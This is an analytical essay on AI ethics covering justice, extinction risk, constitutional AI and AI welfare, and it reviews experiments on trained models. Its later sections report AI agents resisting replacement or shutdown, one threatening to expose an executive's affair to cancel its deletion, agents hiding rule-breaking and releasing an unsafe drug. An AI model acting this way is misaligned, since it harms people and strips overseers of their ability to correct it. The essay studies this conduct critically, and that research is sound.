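A government could preserve human control by forbidding people to delegate certain decisions, even when they want to. This restricts personal autonomy, and someone whose AI adviser serves her better than any human would have good reason to object. Her objection is stronger when her choice affects only her, as when she asks a machine what to eat. But if millions of people let machines decide how to vote, they change who governs everyone else. She may then have reason to accept a limit on her own freedom, for the same reason that voters accept a rule against cancelling the next election.

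## Justice between rich and poor, and between present and future people

A legitimate authority could approve the risks of advanced AI and still distribute them unfairly. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire et al., 2024) cites a 2018 World Economic Forum report that about 90% of people in Mozambique lacked internet access. If AI caused human extinction, a farmer there and a software engineer in San Francisco would both die, but until then the engineer would get far more of AI's benefits. This is a problem of distributive justice, which concerns who gets the benefits and who bears the risks.

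Procedural justice concerns who decides. The farmer has no say in whether a company in California starts a training run, and her government has hardly any. Epistemic justice concerns whose knowledge counts. Suppose a nurse in Maputo reports that a diagnostic program trained mostly on American patients keeps missing malaria. If the developers dismiss her report because they have never heard of her hospital, they wrong her by disregarding what she knows, and patients may die.

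Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. A company could give its product to every clinic in Mozambique without asking anyone there what they needed. An international panel could give every country a seat while its members listened only to people who had worked in Silicon Valley.

### The case against focusing on extinction

Jecker, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, and her four co-authors think that people in AI ethics pay too much attention to existential risk. Their argument touches on all three kinds of justice, and goes roughly like this:

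1. Existential risk makes such good headlines that it diverts attention from the harms AI is doing now.
2. The people who talk about it most are technology executives and longtermists, who have conflicts of interest or represent only a narrow part of humanity. (Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go well is a key moral priority.)
3. Other existential risks, such as nuclear war, are at least as likely as one from AI, and enormous benefits from AI are at least as likely as an existential catastrophe.
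4. So AI's existential risk should get attention in proportion to these other concerns, with special care for people who are already disadvantaged.

The present harms they have in mind include biased algorithms, misinformation and the loss of privacy. In one preliminary study, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses depending on the patient's race or gender. Their shorter piece, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, asks why anyone would worry about algorithmic bias when facing the end of the world. But they recommend a "wide-angle lens" that takes extinction seriously alongside everything else.

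### How the premises look in 2026

Jecker and colleagues open with a Buddhist tale about a hare that mistakes a falling fruit for the end of the world and starts a stampede. The comparison with fears about AI was more apt in 2024 than it is in 2026. To show that the danger isn't pressing, they quote the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who wrote that AI was "not an ongoing or imminent global catastrophic risk". But the quotation comes from a 2008 book and was already sixteen years old when they used it.

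They also claim that forecasters of AI's existential risk have no empirical evidence to draw on. There are no past cases of AI destroying a civilisation from which to estimate the risk, but people can now measure some of the AI abilities and behaviours that would make a catastrophe more likely. In July 2026, AI agents attacked real targets without permission in both the Hugging Face break-in and the UK AI Security Institute's accident. These incidents don't show that extinction is near, but they make it harder to dismiss the danger as speculation about the distant future.

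They also make it harder to separate present harms from future ones. The volunteer maintainer whom an AI agent tried to pressure was a victim in the present, and the same kind of behaviour in a more capable system could be part of a catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* suggested in 2022 that existing kinds of AI could worsen other existential risks. Jecker and her co-authors accept something similar when they say that misinformation could make a pandemic more likely. Where present and future harms have a common cause, the same money can reduce both, but some work on present harms, such as checking a hiring program for sexism, does very little to prevent extinction.

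The premise about conflicts of interest is harder to judge. A conflict of interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Both sides also have such conflicts. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, mention that Nick Clegg wanted current problems to get our full attention. He was then president of global affairs at Meta, which builds AI. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

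OpenAI's record in 2026 supports both a charitable and a cynical reading. In August it paused some of its work, at what it called great cost. A company that talked about danger only for publicity would have had little reason to do that. In November it released another model with Critical hacking skills, days before a rival was due to go public. OpenAI made both decisions itself, so the premise is now most convincing as a complaint about procedure: people with a large financial stake are still deciding how much risk everyone else bears.

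Many longtermists belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Jecker and her co-authors cite *Time* magazine's description of the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties with a degree who lives in North America or Europe. Such a narrow group can still be right about a danger, but it may have a poor idea of what a catastrophe would be like elsewhere, or of which remedies people there would accept. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* gives the example of misinformation wars in Kenya, which began before today's language models. It advises readers to question the framing of existential risk as the most important danger, without playing it down entirely.

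The claim that other existential risks are at least as likely as AI is an assumption, and some people who have tried to estimate the risks disagree with it. *Preventing Existential Risks and Other Disasters* (Singer, Rakić and colleagues, 2025) reports Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of dying out in the next hundred years. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) reports that Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI alone at about one in ten. If Ord is right, AI is a greater existential risk than nuclear war, pandemics and climate change combined.

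Ord admits that his overall figure is very rough. He kept it in a 2024 update, where he was somewhat reassured by the industry's focus on chatbots, which he thought less dangerous because they are not agents. Companies now build agents too, so that reason for reassurance largely no longer holds.

But suppose the risks are equal. Jecker and colleagues think it would be inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about nuclear weapons. That's fair, but people could also remove the inconsistency by doing more about nuclear weapons. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which leaders of several AI companies signed, already listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

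As for benefits, Jecker and her co-authors point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and to halicin and abaucin, two new antibiotics that researchers found with AI's help. These achievements came from specialised systems, so they don't show that slowing down general-purpose AI would prevent similar discoveries. Jecker and her co-authors reply that it might be impossible in practice to tell which research is dangerous. This reply is weaker now that developers test their models for at least some dangerous abilities. Even if the benefits and risks were equally likely, they wouldn't balance, because extinction, unlike a delay in the benefits, is permanent.

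Their concern about who gets the benefits has, if anything, become more pressing. OpenAI's staged access to Astra's advanced security skills may well be the safest way to release them. But a hospital in Mozambique also needs to repair its software, and it is less likely than an American bank to have contacts at OpenAI. A fair access programme would have to look for such hospitals instead of waiting for them to apply.

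### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The first premise is partly a testable claim about psychology. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

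Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how big the impact would be if they happened.

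If existential risk distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should worry less about these harms than the control group does. The table shows how much their ratings differed from the control group's. The values in the last column are corrected for the large number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, and those below 0.05 are conventionally considered significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
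|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | First | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

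The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, and mostly didn't make them less worried about immediate harm. Only the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment suggests distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance, but it disappeared in the third experiment, which was larger and asked each person to rate more statements. Every group in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

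Oddly, people rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally, even though they were asked to suppose the harm had happened. It's hard to believe they thought job losses were as bad as the end of humanity, so some may not have been picturing extinction.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, but Jecker and colleagues were mainly worried about public debate. A survey respondent can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, whereas a foundation has to divide a limited budget and a newspaper has limited space on its front page. The experiments also showed people headlines on only one occasion, while a minister may hear about extinction from the same advisers for years. And all the participants lived in the United States or Britain, so we can't infer from the results what people in Kenya or Brazil would think.

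*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

There is some indirect evidence about funding. Ord estimated in 2020 that humanity spends less than 0.001% of world output on reducing the risk of extinction. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so this is under $1 billion for all extinction risks combined. Investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI in 2023, according to figures quoted by Swoboda and colleagues. Spending on AI safety has probably grown considerably since 2020. Even so, work on present harms seems to lose far more money to building AI than to preventing extinction.

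Some critics would answer that worries about extinction help attract all that investment by making AI sound powerful. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for this. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the money, and that the rapid progress then made people worry.

According to *Big bang, low bar*, politicians had discussed existential risk in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament by the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. European legislators, at least, still paid attention to present harms, since the AI Act that the EU passed the following year bans AI that manipulates people. Nobody knows whether they would have done more about these harms if they had heard less about extinction. To find out, someone would have to follow the same regulators and foundations over several years and see what they dropped when they took up existential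 risk.

### Two worlds

Justice between a farmer in Mozambique and an engineer in San Francisco concerns people alive today. Longtermists say that justice also has to include people who aren't born yet, and that extinction would be worse than any other disaster because it would prevent all of them from living.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Émile Torres isolates this claim. World A has 11 billion people and World B has 10 billion. The same catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in World A and none in World B. Torres asks whether the catastrophe in World B is worse.

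Torres divides the possible answers into three groups, which differ over whether it matters that humanity no longer exists once the dying is over. Let D stand for the badness of the suffering and the early deaths, which is the same in both worlds. The badness of the catastrophe in World B is then

- D on an equivalence view, because extinction is bad only in so far as people suffer or die early
- D + L on a further-loss view, where L is the badness of losing everything that would have come afterwards
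- D − G on a pro-extinctionist view, where G is how much better it is, supposedly, that there are no more people.

Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications. The main argument for it is that once everyone is dead, nobody is left to suffer from humanity's absence. Derek Parfit disagreed. He thought the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%. The reasons given by those who agree with him include the happy lives nobody will live and the scientific and artistic projects nobody will finish. Pro-extinctionists often argue that human life contains too much suffering, or that humans do too much damage to other species.

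Torres imagines a superintelligence that uses good arguments to persuade everybody not to have children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist would have no objection, since nobody dies early or against their will. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". I suspect most people would find Sidgwick's verdict absurd but would still be sad about the empty planet.

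### What the numbers would justify

L can become very large. Torres cites a calculation by the astronomer Carl Sagan, who supposed that humanity survives for another 10 million years with a constant population and lifetimes of 100 years. That would mean 500 trillion future people. If preventing one of those lives is as bad as ending an existing one, letting a million people die today would be justified whenever it lowered the chance of extinction by more than

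1,000,000 / 500,000,000,000,000 = 1 in 500 million

Nobody can measure a change that small, so a person who reasons this way could defend almost any sacrifice by claiming a tiny effect on the distant future. *A Sleight of Hand* (2024), a commentary on Jecker's article, objects that this reasoning lets abstract and uncertain benefits for an endless number of people outweigh concrete harms to people alive now.

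Longtermists can think that future people matter and still accept that some things may not be done to present people for the sake of future ones. The four principles of bioethics already work this way, since beneficence has to be weighed against non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity* (Law, Syropoulos and Earp, 2024) proposes a "multigenerational bioethics" that would consider present needs and future risks together. That seems the right aim, though it leaves open how much each should count.

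### Can anyone wrong people who never exist?

Jecker and colleagues have a more basic objection to longtermism. They say that if AI wipes out humanity, the people who would have lived later "are not wronged by never having existed". The thought is that only people who exist at some point can be wronged.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Of four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong, she accepts two on contractualist grounds: the pain and death of existing people, and the psychological trauma. She rejects the other two, the loss of future lives and the loss of civilisation and rational life. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to her assumption that merely possible people can't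 be harmed by not existing and so have no claim to be born.

Jecker's claim about merely possible people is plausible, but it does not cover today's two billion children, most of whom hope to be alive in 2070. It also does not apply to a catastrophe that leaves survivors, because a girl born in 2090 into the ruins of a collapsed civilisation would exist and could complain about those who ruined it.

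Her complaint runs into what philosophers call the non-identity problem. A huge catastrophe changes who meets whom, so without it her parents might never have had her. If her life is still worth living, it's hard to say that the catastrophe made her worse off. Many philosophers conclude that people can act wrongly without making any particular person worse off. If they are right, extinction could be wrong even though the people who never exist have no complaint.

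### Vilaça's reply to Torres

Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, criticises Torres's article on superintelligence, though not the two-worlds case. Vilaça argues that Torres barely reviewed the literature before claiming that philosophers lack a robust framework for these questions. He also says it isn't clear why these three positions are the main ones, and objects to Torres's use of the name "consensus view" for the claim that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or involuntary early death.

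These complaints about scholarship are reasonable, but they don't much weaken the distinctions themselves. Someone who rejects the three positions has to describe a fourth. Torres has no survey to prove the consensus, but probably few people think that killing everyone would be acceptable.

Vilaça also worries that superintelligence is a "charismatic" threat, one that captures the imagination without enough evidence and makes people overlook duller dangers. This matters when dividing money between threats, but it doesn't affect the two-worlds case, where the death toll is 10 billion whatever the cause.

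He is also understandably annoyed that Torres linked "digital eugenics" to an article he wrote with Andrea Lavazza. The two asked what kind of artificial successor might preserve some human value if extinction were already unavoidable, but they did not recommend replacing anyone.

### Reasons that don't depend on the theory

The table shows which reasons for preventing a violent extinction each position accepts.

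| Reason | Equivalence | Further-loss | Pro-extinctionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now would suffer | Yes | Yes | Nearly always |
| They would die early and against their will | Yes | Yes | Nearly always |
| Knowing that everything was ending would add to their despair | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Future people would never live | No | Usually | No |
| Art, science and other projects would end | No | Often | No, or something else outweighs it |

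The phrase "nearly always" allows for a few exceptions, such as the Gaia Liberation Front, which wants to exterminate humanity with engineered diseases. Epicurus also argued that death can't harm the person who dies. Someone who accepts his argument might see nothing bad in an instant, painless extinction, at least on an equivalence view. But respect for autonomy still counts against killing people who want to live, even painlessly.

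The shared reasons are strong enough for most practical purposes. The earlier example about delaying an AI system counted only the 8 billion people now alive, and delay was still much better under its starting assumptions. Counting future generations changes the conclusion mainly when protecting them would require large sacrifices from present people, which is also where people disagree most.

The shared reasons are also harder to misunderstand. Torres points out that Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include a superintelligence. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count descendants of another species as human if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. So two governments could promise to prevent human extinction even if one of them was content for machines to replace us. A promise to prevent the deaths of people now living would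 be much less ambiguous.

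## AI systems as followers of moral principles, and as beings who may be owed something

So far, the people applying the four principles have been doctors, officials and the staff of AI companies. But developers also write down moral principles and train AI systems to follow them, so it matters how well a machine can apply a rule such as "do no harm". Some philosophers also think people might one day owe duties to an AI system, as doctors do to a patient.

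### How written principles get into a model

In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, introduced constitutional AI, a method that trains a model using a "constitution", a set of principles in ordinary language. *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) gives an example. A model trained only to be helpful was asked for a good way to steal a wallet from someone's trousers, and it explained how to distract the victim. Over several rounds, a second model criticised this answer against the constitution and rewrote it as a refusal. The researchers then trained the first model on many pairs of questions and rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones, so that it would refuse without looking anything up.

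Developers can add a stage in which a model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. They then reward the model in training for giving answers like the ones picked.

Del Pinal and colleagues compared rewritten answers to the wallet question under two very different constitutions. The answer cited integrity and other people's dignity and property under the constitution that emphasised virtue, and the assistant's duty to serve humanity under the one that emphasised obedience. Both answers were refusals, so a refusal alone doesn't show which principles a model has learned.

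Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude is a long essay rather than a list of rules. Its central aim is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". Anthropic doesn't tell Claude which moral theory is true. It asks for a strong default towards conventional behaviour and norms that most people accept, such as those against murder, torture and lying and in favour of fairness and keeping promises. (Whether all cultures share such norms is a separate question.) If Claude reaches a conclusion that seriously conflicts with these norms, it should take that as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

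Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI, generally above its other ethical values. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to take part, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down. Anthropic asks this because training is unreliable. A model could end up with bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to correct it. Anthropic also prohibits a few things absolutely, such as helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Claude's principles are therefore partly ranked, unlike the four principles of bioethics.

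### Whether trained models follow their principles

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied which principles work best. They took 185 principles from sources that included an earlier Anthropic constitution and a psychological theory of human values, and phrased each as "Choose the response that...". A small model, Llama-3-8B, used each principle to choose between two answers in 1,800 conversations, and the researchers checked whether people had preferred the same answer.

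The principles matched people's choices 57.8% of the time on average, and the best one matched only 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Positive wording ("most reliable" rather than "least unreliable") raised the odds of a match by 27%, which would increase a 55% match rate to only about 61%.

The researchers then trained one model on 58 Anthropic principles and another on 15 of the 58. Llama-3-8B judged whether each model's answers fit a given principle better than those of a baseline model without this training. The 58-principle model won 63% of these comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62% on caution about medical advice, but only 25% on putting humanity first and 23% on ethical sensitivity. It averaged 45.5% over all the principles, so by this measure training made the model slightly worse at following its own constitution. It did become safer, with its score for resisting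 jailbreaks rising from 0.447 to 0.580, and the model trained on only 15 principles reached 0.679.

Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models learn specific prohibitions more easily than broad positive ideals. In bioethical terms, the models learned something like non-maleficence more readily than beneficence. This difference can't fully explain the scores, because the researchers classed the lowest-scoring principle, ethical sensitivity, as a negative one. The judge may also rate a model that refuses more often as less friendly and less useful to humanity. The judge was the same kind of small model that agreed with people only 57.8% of the time, so we can infer little from these results about today's much larger systems.

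To follow a principle, an AI system also has to know what to give up for it. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AIRiskDilemmas, a collection of 3,000 stories in which an AI system has to choose between two actions. In one, it discovers that another AI has been manipulating its test results, but exposing this would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the stories and labelled each action with the values that support it, from a list of 16. Chiu and colleagues counted each choice as a win for the values supporting the chosen action over those supporting the other, then ranked each model's values with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

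The models' choices bore little relation to their stated values. When the researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly, both ranked privacy 14th out of 16 values, but it came first in their dilemma choices. The rank correlation between the two lists, which would be 1 if they were identical and −1 if they were reversed, was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. With only 16 values to rank, neither figure is clearly different from zero, so the lists look unrelated rather than opposed. Chiu and colleagues call the choices "revealed" preferences, which slightly overstates the evidence because the models were still only writing answers about stories.

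They also calculated how each value was associated with risky behaviour:

relative risk = P(risky behaviour | the value supports the action) / P(risky behaviour | it does not)

Actions supported by truthfulness were 0.22 times as likely as others to involve seeking power. Actions supported by care were 1.69 times as likely to involve deception and 1.98 times as likely to violate someone's privacy. Medicine has a long history of doctors lying to patients for their own good, and beneficence without enough respect for autonomy produces the same behaviour in a machine.

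Some of these associations are nearly true by definition, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled both the values and the risks. HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, provides a more independent check. Across 28 models, those that ranked care higher tended to do worse on it (correlation of −0.48). But the models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that prioritising care made them less safe. The stories are all in English, and Chiu and colleagues warn that their list of values may lean towards Western ideas.

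### Why a dutiful AI might still be dangerous

D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that even if training worked perfectly, a system that reliably followed a respectable moral theory could endanger everyone. D'Alessandro thinks the danger in deontology, the family of theories based on duties, comes from the great weight it gives to not harming people, which is also why it looks like the safest choice.

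Many deontologists hold that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for giving someone a similar benefit. That is why it seems wrong to kill one person to save one other. D’Alessandro uses the same idea to construct an argument for anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children:

1. Having a child causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
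2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The expected benefits of being born are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So having children is wrong.

The third step depends on a number. If a unit of harm counts k times as much as a unit of benefit, having a child is permissible only when

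benefit > k × harm

A life with three times as much good as bad passes this test if k is 2 but fails it if k is 10. One could avoid the conclusion by choosing a low k, but D'Alessandro points out that the closer k gets to 1, the more the theory resembles consequentialism.

An AI that accepted the conclusion wouldn't necessarily attack anyone. Deontological rules usually forbid each agent from doing certain things itself, so the AI might just refuse to help with fertility treatment, or switch itself off. D'Alessandro describes two ways it could do something worse.

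First, the AI might expect people to use it to colonise the galaxy or mass-produce digital minds, which could make it responsible for creating 10^23 beings or more. Some deontologists think we may commit a few wrongs now to stop ourselves from committing many more later. An AI that agreed with them might decide to disable or sterilise the roughly 10^10 people alive today.

The AI might instead rely on persuasion, which looks permissible on almost any moral theory. It would need to convince only a few leaders, who could then persuade or coerce everyone else. An equivalence theorist, in Torres's sense, might not object to humanity ending this way, but D'Alessandro does, because the choice would come from a campaign by a highly motivated and perhaps superhumanly persuasive machine rather than from people's own deliberation.

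This argument also applies to the four principles of bioethics. D’Alessandro notes that a theory of prima facie duties like Ross's can lead to the same result. The duty not to harm existing people may be strong, but the duty not to create far more people who will suffer could be stronger.

The best reply is that D'Alessandro's AI is certain of one theory and follows it whatever it implies. Most people who learned that their moral theory condemned all parents would decide that the theory was mistaken. D'Alessandro agrees, but says we can't rely on an AI to do the same. Anthropic tries to make an AI do so by instructing it to distrust conclusions that conflict with widely shared norms. If this works, D'Alessandro's argument is a good reason not to train an AI on a single theory. It isn't a reason to abandon moral training, which he doesn't recommend doing.

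The reply doesn't undermine his practical advice. When a catastrophe is possible and a system's morality conflicts with its safety, he thinks developers should put safety first, partly because people can relax a safety measure later but can't reverse extinction. Developers also can't be sure that a system has the right morality or applies it correctly. He warns against an absolute rule against risking serious harm, since it would forbid almost everything. A rule that forbids actions above a certain level of risk is more workable, but a system can't use it to decide which of two forbidden actions is less bad.

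### Noticing that something is wrong

The bioethicist Larry Churchill doubts that clearer principles would help much. In *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?* (2026), he argues that ethics requires more than reasoning. People also need emotion, imagination, memory and good habits, which together form an "ethical sensibility" that alerts them to moral problems. An AI could reason brilliantly about an ethical issue but fail to recognise one when it appears. A principle is useful only to someone who can interpret it in situations that nobody foresaw. People learn to do this slowly, with help from mentors, and Churchill writes that ethics, unlike music and mathematics, "has no prodigies".

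For example, before the doctor treating the Jehovah's Witness could apply any principle to her decision, he had to wonder whether a relative was making it for her.

But people can test whether a machine notices a problem without first settling whether it has emotions, and a machine can go wrong even when it does notice. Del Pinal and colleagues put an AI agent in charge of email at a fictional drug company. The chief medical officer had warned that about 3% of patients might have a serious reaction to a new drug, and the executives had decided to launch it anyway. In one run, an agent trained on the virtue constitution wrote in its private notes that this "creates an ethical dilemma", then released the shipment. The same model released the drug in 48% of 240 runs.

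The warning was in the inbox, so the agent didn't need much sensibility to spot it. But the example does support another of Churchill's points, that respecting a boundary involves more than knowing where it is. He mentions AI agents that realised they had broken rules and covered their tracks, as if they had learned only to avoid punishment. However, the doctors at Tuskegee had emotions, mentors and years of training, and they still let the study continue. If sensibility isn't enough for people, machines need outside checks even if they acquire it. Churchill allows that an AI might grow morally, but he sees no reason to expect it to develop only the better human traits.

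### What it would take to be owed something

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. A hospital scanner matters only because patients need it, but a laboratory mouse also matters because it can suffer. The most common view is that moral status requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Some philosophers think that having goals and the ability to reflect on them might be enough, even without feelings.

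In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon meet one of these standards, and that companies should start preparing. They don't claim that any system already does. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini think some existing AI agents may already have wellbeing, because these agents act on something like beliefs and desires.

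*Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that the Vatican published in 2025, makes a religious case against giving AI such standing. According to the note, human intelligence belongs to a living body and to relationships with others, and human worth comes from being made in God's image rather than from any skill. On this view, an AI that could do everything a person can do would still lack a person's dignity. Even if that's true, an AI might still be owed something, since a mouse also lacks that dignity and most people think it is wrong to torture one. A more serious challenge to the idea of AI welfare is the secular argument that feelings evolved to keep living bodies alive and that software has nothing comparable at stake. If that's right, an AI can't suffer, but nobody knows whether feeling requires a living body.

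Asking an AI system about its interests doesn't tell us much about whether it has any. When Del Pinal and colleagues asked their small helpful-only model whether it was happy for humans to monitor its every move, it said no, because it valued its privacy. After further training, the version with the virtue constitution took the anti-monitoring side on 68% of statements about monitoring, compared with 12% for the version with the obedience constitution. Ten short articles and a couple of thousand training examples were enough to produce either answer, so neither is good evidence about whether the model has an interest in privacy.

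If a system did have moral status, non-maleficence would require developers not to distress it without good reason, for instance through pointless abuse in tests. The principle might also count against deleting the system. Anthropic has let some Claude models end abusive conversations, and has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models it has released. These measures require little of the company, so they make sense even if the chance that Claude has interests is small.

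Beneficence is harder to apply because nobody knows what would be good for an AI. Having more conversations, for example, might benefit it, burden it, or do neither.

Autonomy is the most difficult principle to apply to AI systems. A model can't consent to its training beforehand because it doesn't exist yet, and afterwards its answer reflects preferences the developer gave it. A model trained to enjoy serving people will probably say that it does. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that it would be wrong to create beings with a moral status like ours and design them to be content with servitude. It is hard to imagine an AI whose preferences nobody had shaped, and parents shape their children's preferences too, but parents usually hope their children will become independent.

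Even a system with full moral status wouldn't have an unlimited right to refuse shutdown. People might have to confine it even though it had done nothing wrong, just as they might have to quarantine an infected person, but they would owe it the least harmful form of confinement that works.

### Borrowing the rules of animal research

Researchers already have rules for experimenting on beings that can't consent. In 1959 William Russell and Rex Burch proposed three: replace animals where possible with something that can't suffer, reduce the number of animals used, and refine procedures to cause less distress. These rules look promising for AI because they let useful research continue while people are unsure how much the subjects can feel.

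These principles would apply to one of Del Pinal and colleagues' experiments, in which an agent read in its inbox that a company planned to replace it. The researchers ran this test 480 times on each model.

Replacement would mean using a simpler system that is less likely to have interests. But the test is meant to show how capable agents behave, and researchers can't learn much about that from a simple system. Scientists who study chimpanzees have the same problem, since the features that make chimpanzees useful substitutes for humans are also reasons not to experiment on them.

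Reduction is more practical. The 480 runs were 48 prompts repeated ten times each, and the researchers acknowledged that ten answers to the same prompt are not independent, so halving the repetitions would have lost some precision but much less than half of the information. For rare and catastrophic failures, though, reduction conflicts with safety, because ruling them out takes thousands of tests without a failure, regardless of how the system may feel about being tested.

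The comparison with animals fails for refinement. A vet can often tell from a mouse's posture, appetite and stress hormones that it is in pain, because mice and humans share much of their biology. AI has no such signs. A developer who trained a model to stop complaining would remove the only visible symptom of any distress, and might do nothing about the distress itself.

### Flourishing or safety

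Del Pinal and colleagues asked whether principles that would be good for an AI are also safe for humanity. They used three sets of principles, or constitutions. The virtuous constitution, based on Aristotle's ethics, tells a model to judge instructions for itself, respect itself and refuse degradation. The subordinate constitution, based on his notorious account of the "natural slave", tells a model to leave the choice of goals to humans. The generic constitution tells a model to be helpful and harmless.

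They first trained versions of a small model, Mistral-7B, and asked each one whether it endorsed 779 statements on topics such as acquiring power and avoiding human oversight. The virtuous version gave the risky answer 53.5% of the time, the generic version 37.1% and the subordinate version 15.4%. In another experiment, they started with a generic model that gave risky answers 32.3% of the time. Further training on virtuous examples raised this rate to 52.9%, and training on subordinate examples lowered it to 14.6%.

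They then trained two larger models, Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral-Large, and also tested them as office agents. In some scenarios, the company had decided to replace the agent or limit its powers, and the researchers recorded how often the agent acted against that decision. In others, such as the drug launch, an employer ordered something that the company's own expert considered unlawful or unsafe.

| Measure | Model | No constitution | Virtuous | Subordinate |
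|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the risky answer | Qwen3.5-35B | 49.8% | 49.7% | 29.1% |
| | Mistral-Large | 60.3% | 51.1% | 35.6% |
| Acted against a decision about itself | Qwen3.5-35B | 54.3% | 51.2% | 29.3% |
| | Mistral-Large | 51.6% | 42.5% | 20.2% |
| Carried out the harmful order | Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 8.5% | 63.0% |
| | Mistral-Large | 78.2% | 63.3% | 82.9% |

The subordinate agents were much easier to control, but this was also true for bad employers. On Qwen, they carried out harmful orders about seven times as often as the virtuous agents. The gap was smaller on Mistral-Large, where even the virtuous agents usually obeyed.

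Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers face two trade-offs. Making an AI more subordinate reduces the risk that it will escape human control, but is worse for the AI, if it can flourish at all, and makes it easier to misuse. Their results support the second trade-off well. The first is less certain because they didn't measure flourishing. They assumed, following Aristotle, that an intelligent agent needs self-respect and projects of its own to flourish. Someone who thinks wellbeing consists of pleasure could reply that a contented servant is well off.

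The table also suggests that the paper's title is too strong. On these measures, the virtuous models were no riskier than the ones with no constitution, so virtue training mostly failed to reduce the risk rather than creating it. The result for the generic model gives the title some support, as does a further test in which Qwen agents had to decide whether to give up control when a user pressed them to. On a scale where 10 meant the most resistance, the virtuous agents averaged 5.95, compared with 4.83 for those with no constitution and 3.85 for the subordinate ones.

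A model told to judge instructions for itself will defer less, so the result was partly built into the design. To check how much the detailed wording mattered, the researchers replaced the ten articles with a single sentence, such as "Be virtuous." The Qwen agents still acted against decisions about themselves 43.7% of the time, well above the subordinate figure, so the detailed wording explains only some of the difference.

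The definition of "risky" is a bigger problem. Some of the 779 statements are about wanting to be more creative, which poses little threat to civilisation. One of the virtuous agents also behaved in a way Aristotle would not have called virtuous. In a scenario that told it to put business results ahead of ethics, it threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled its deletion.

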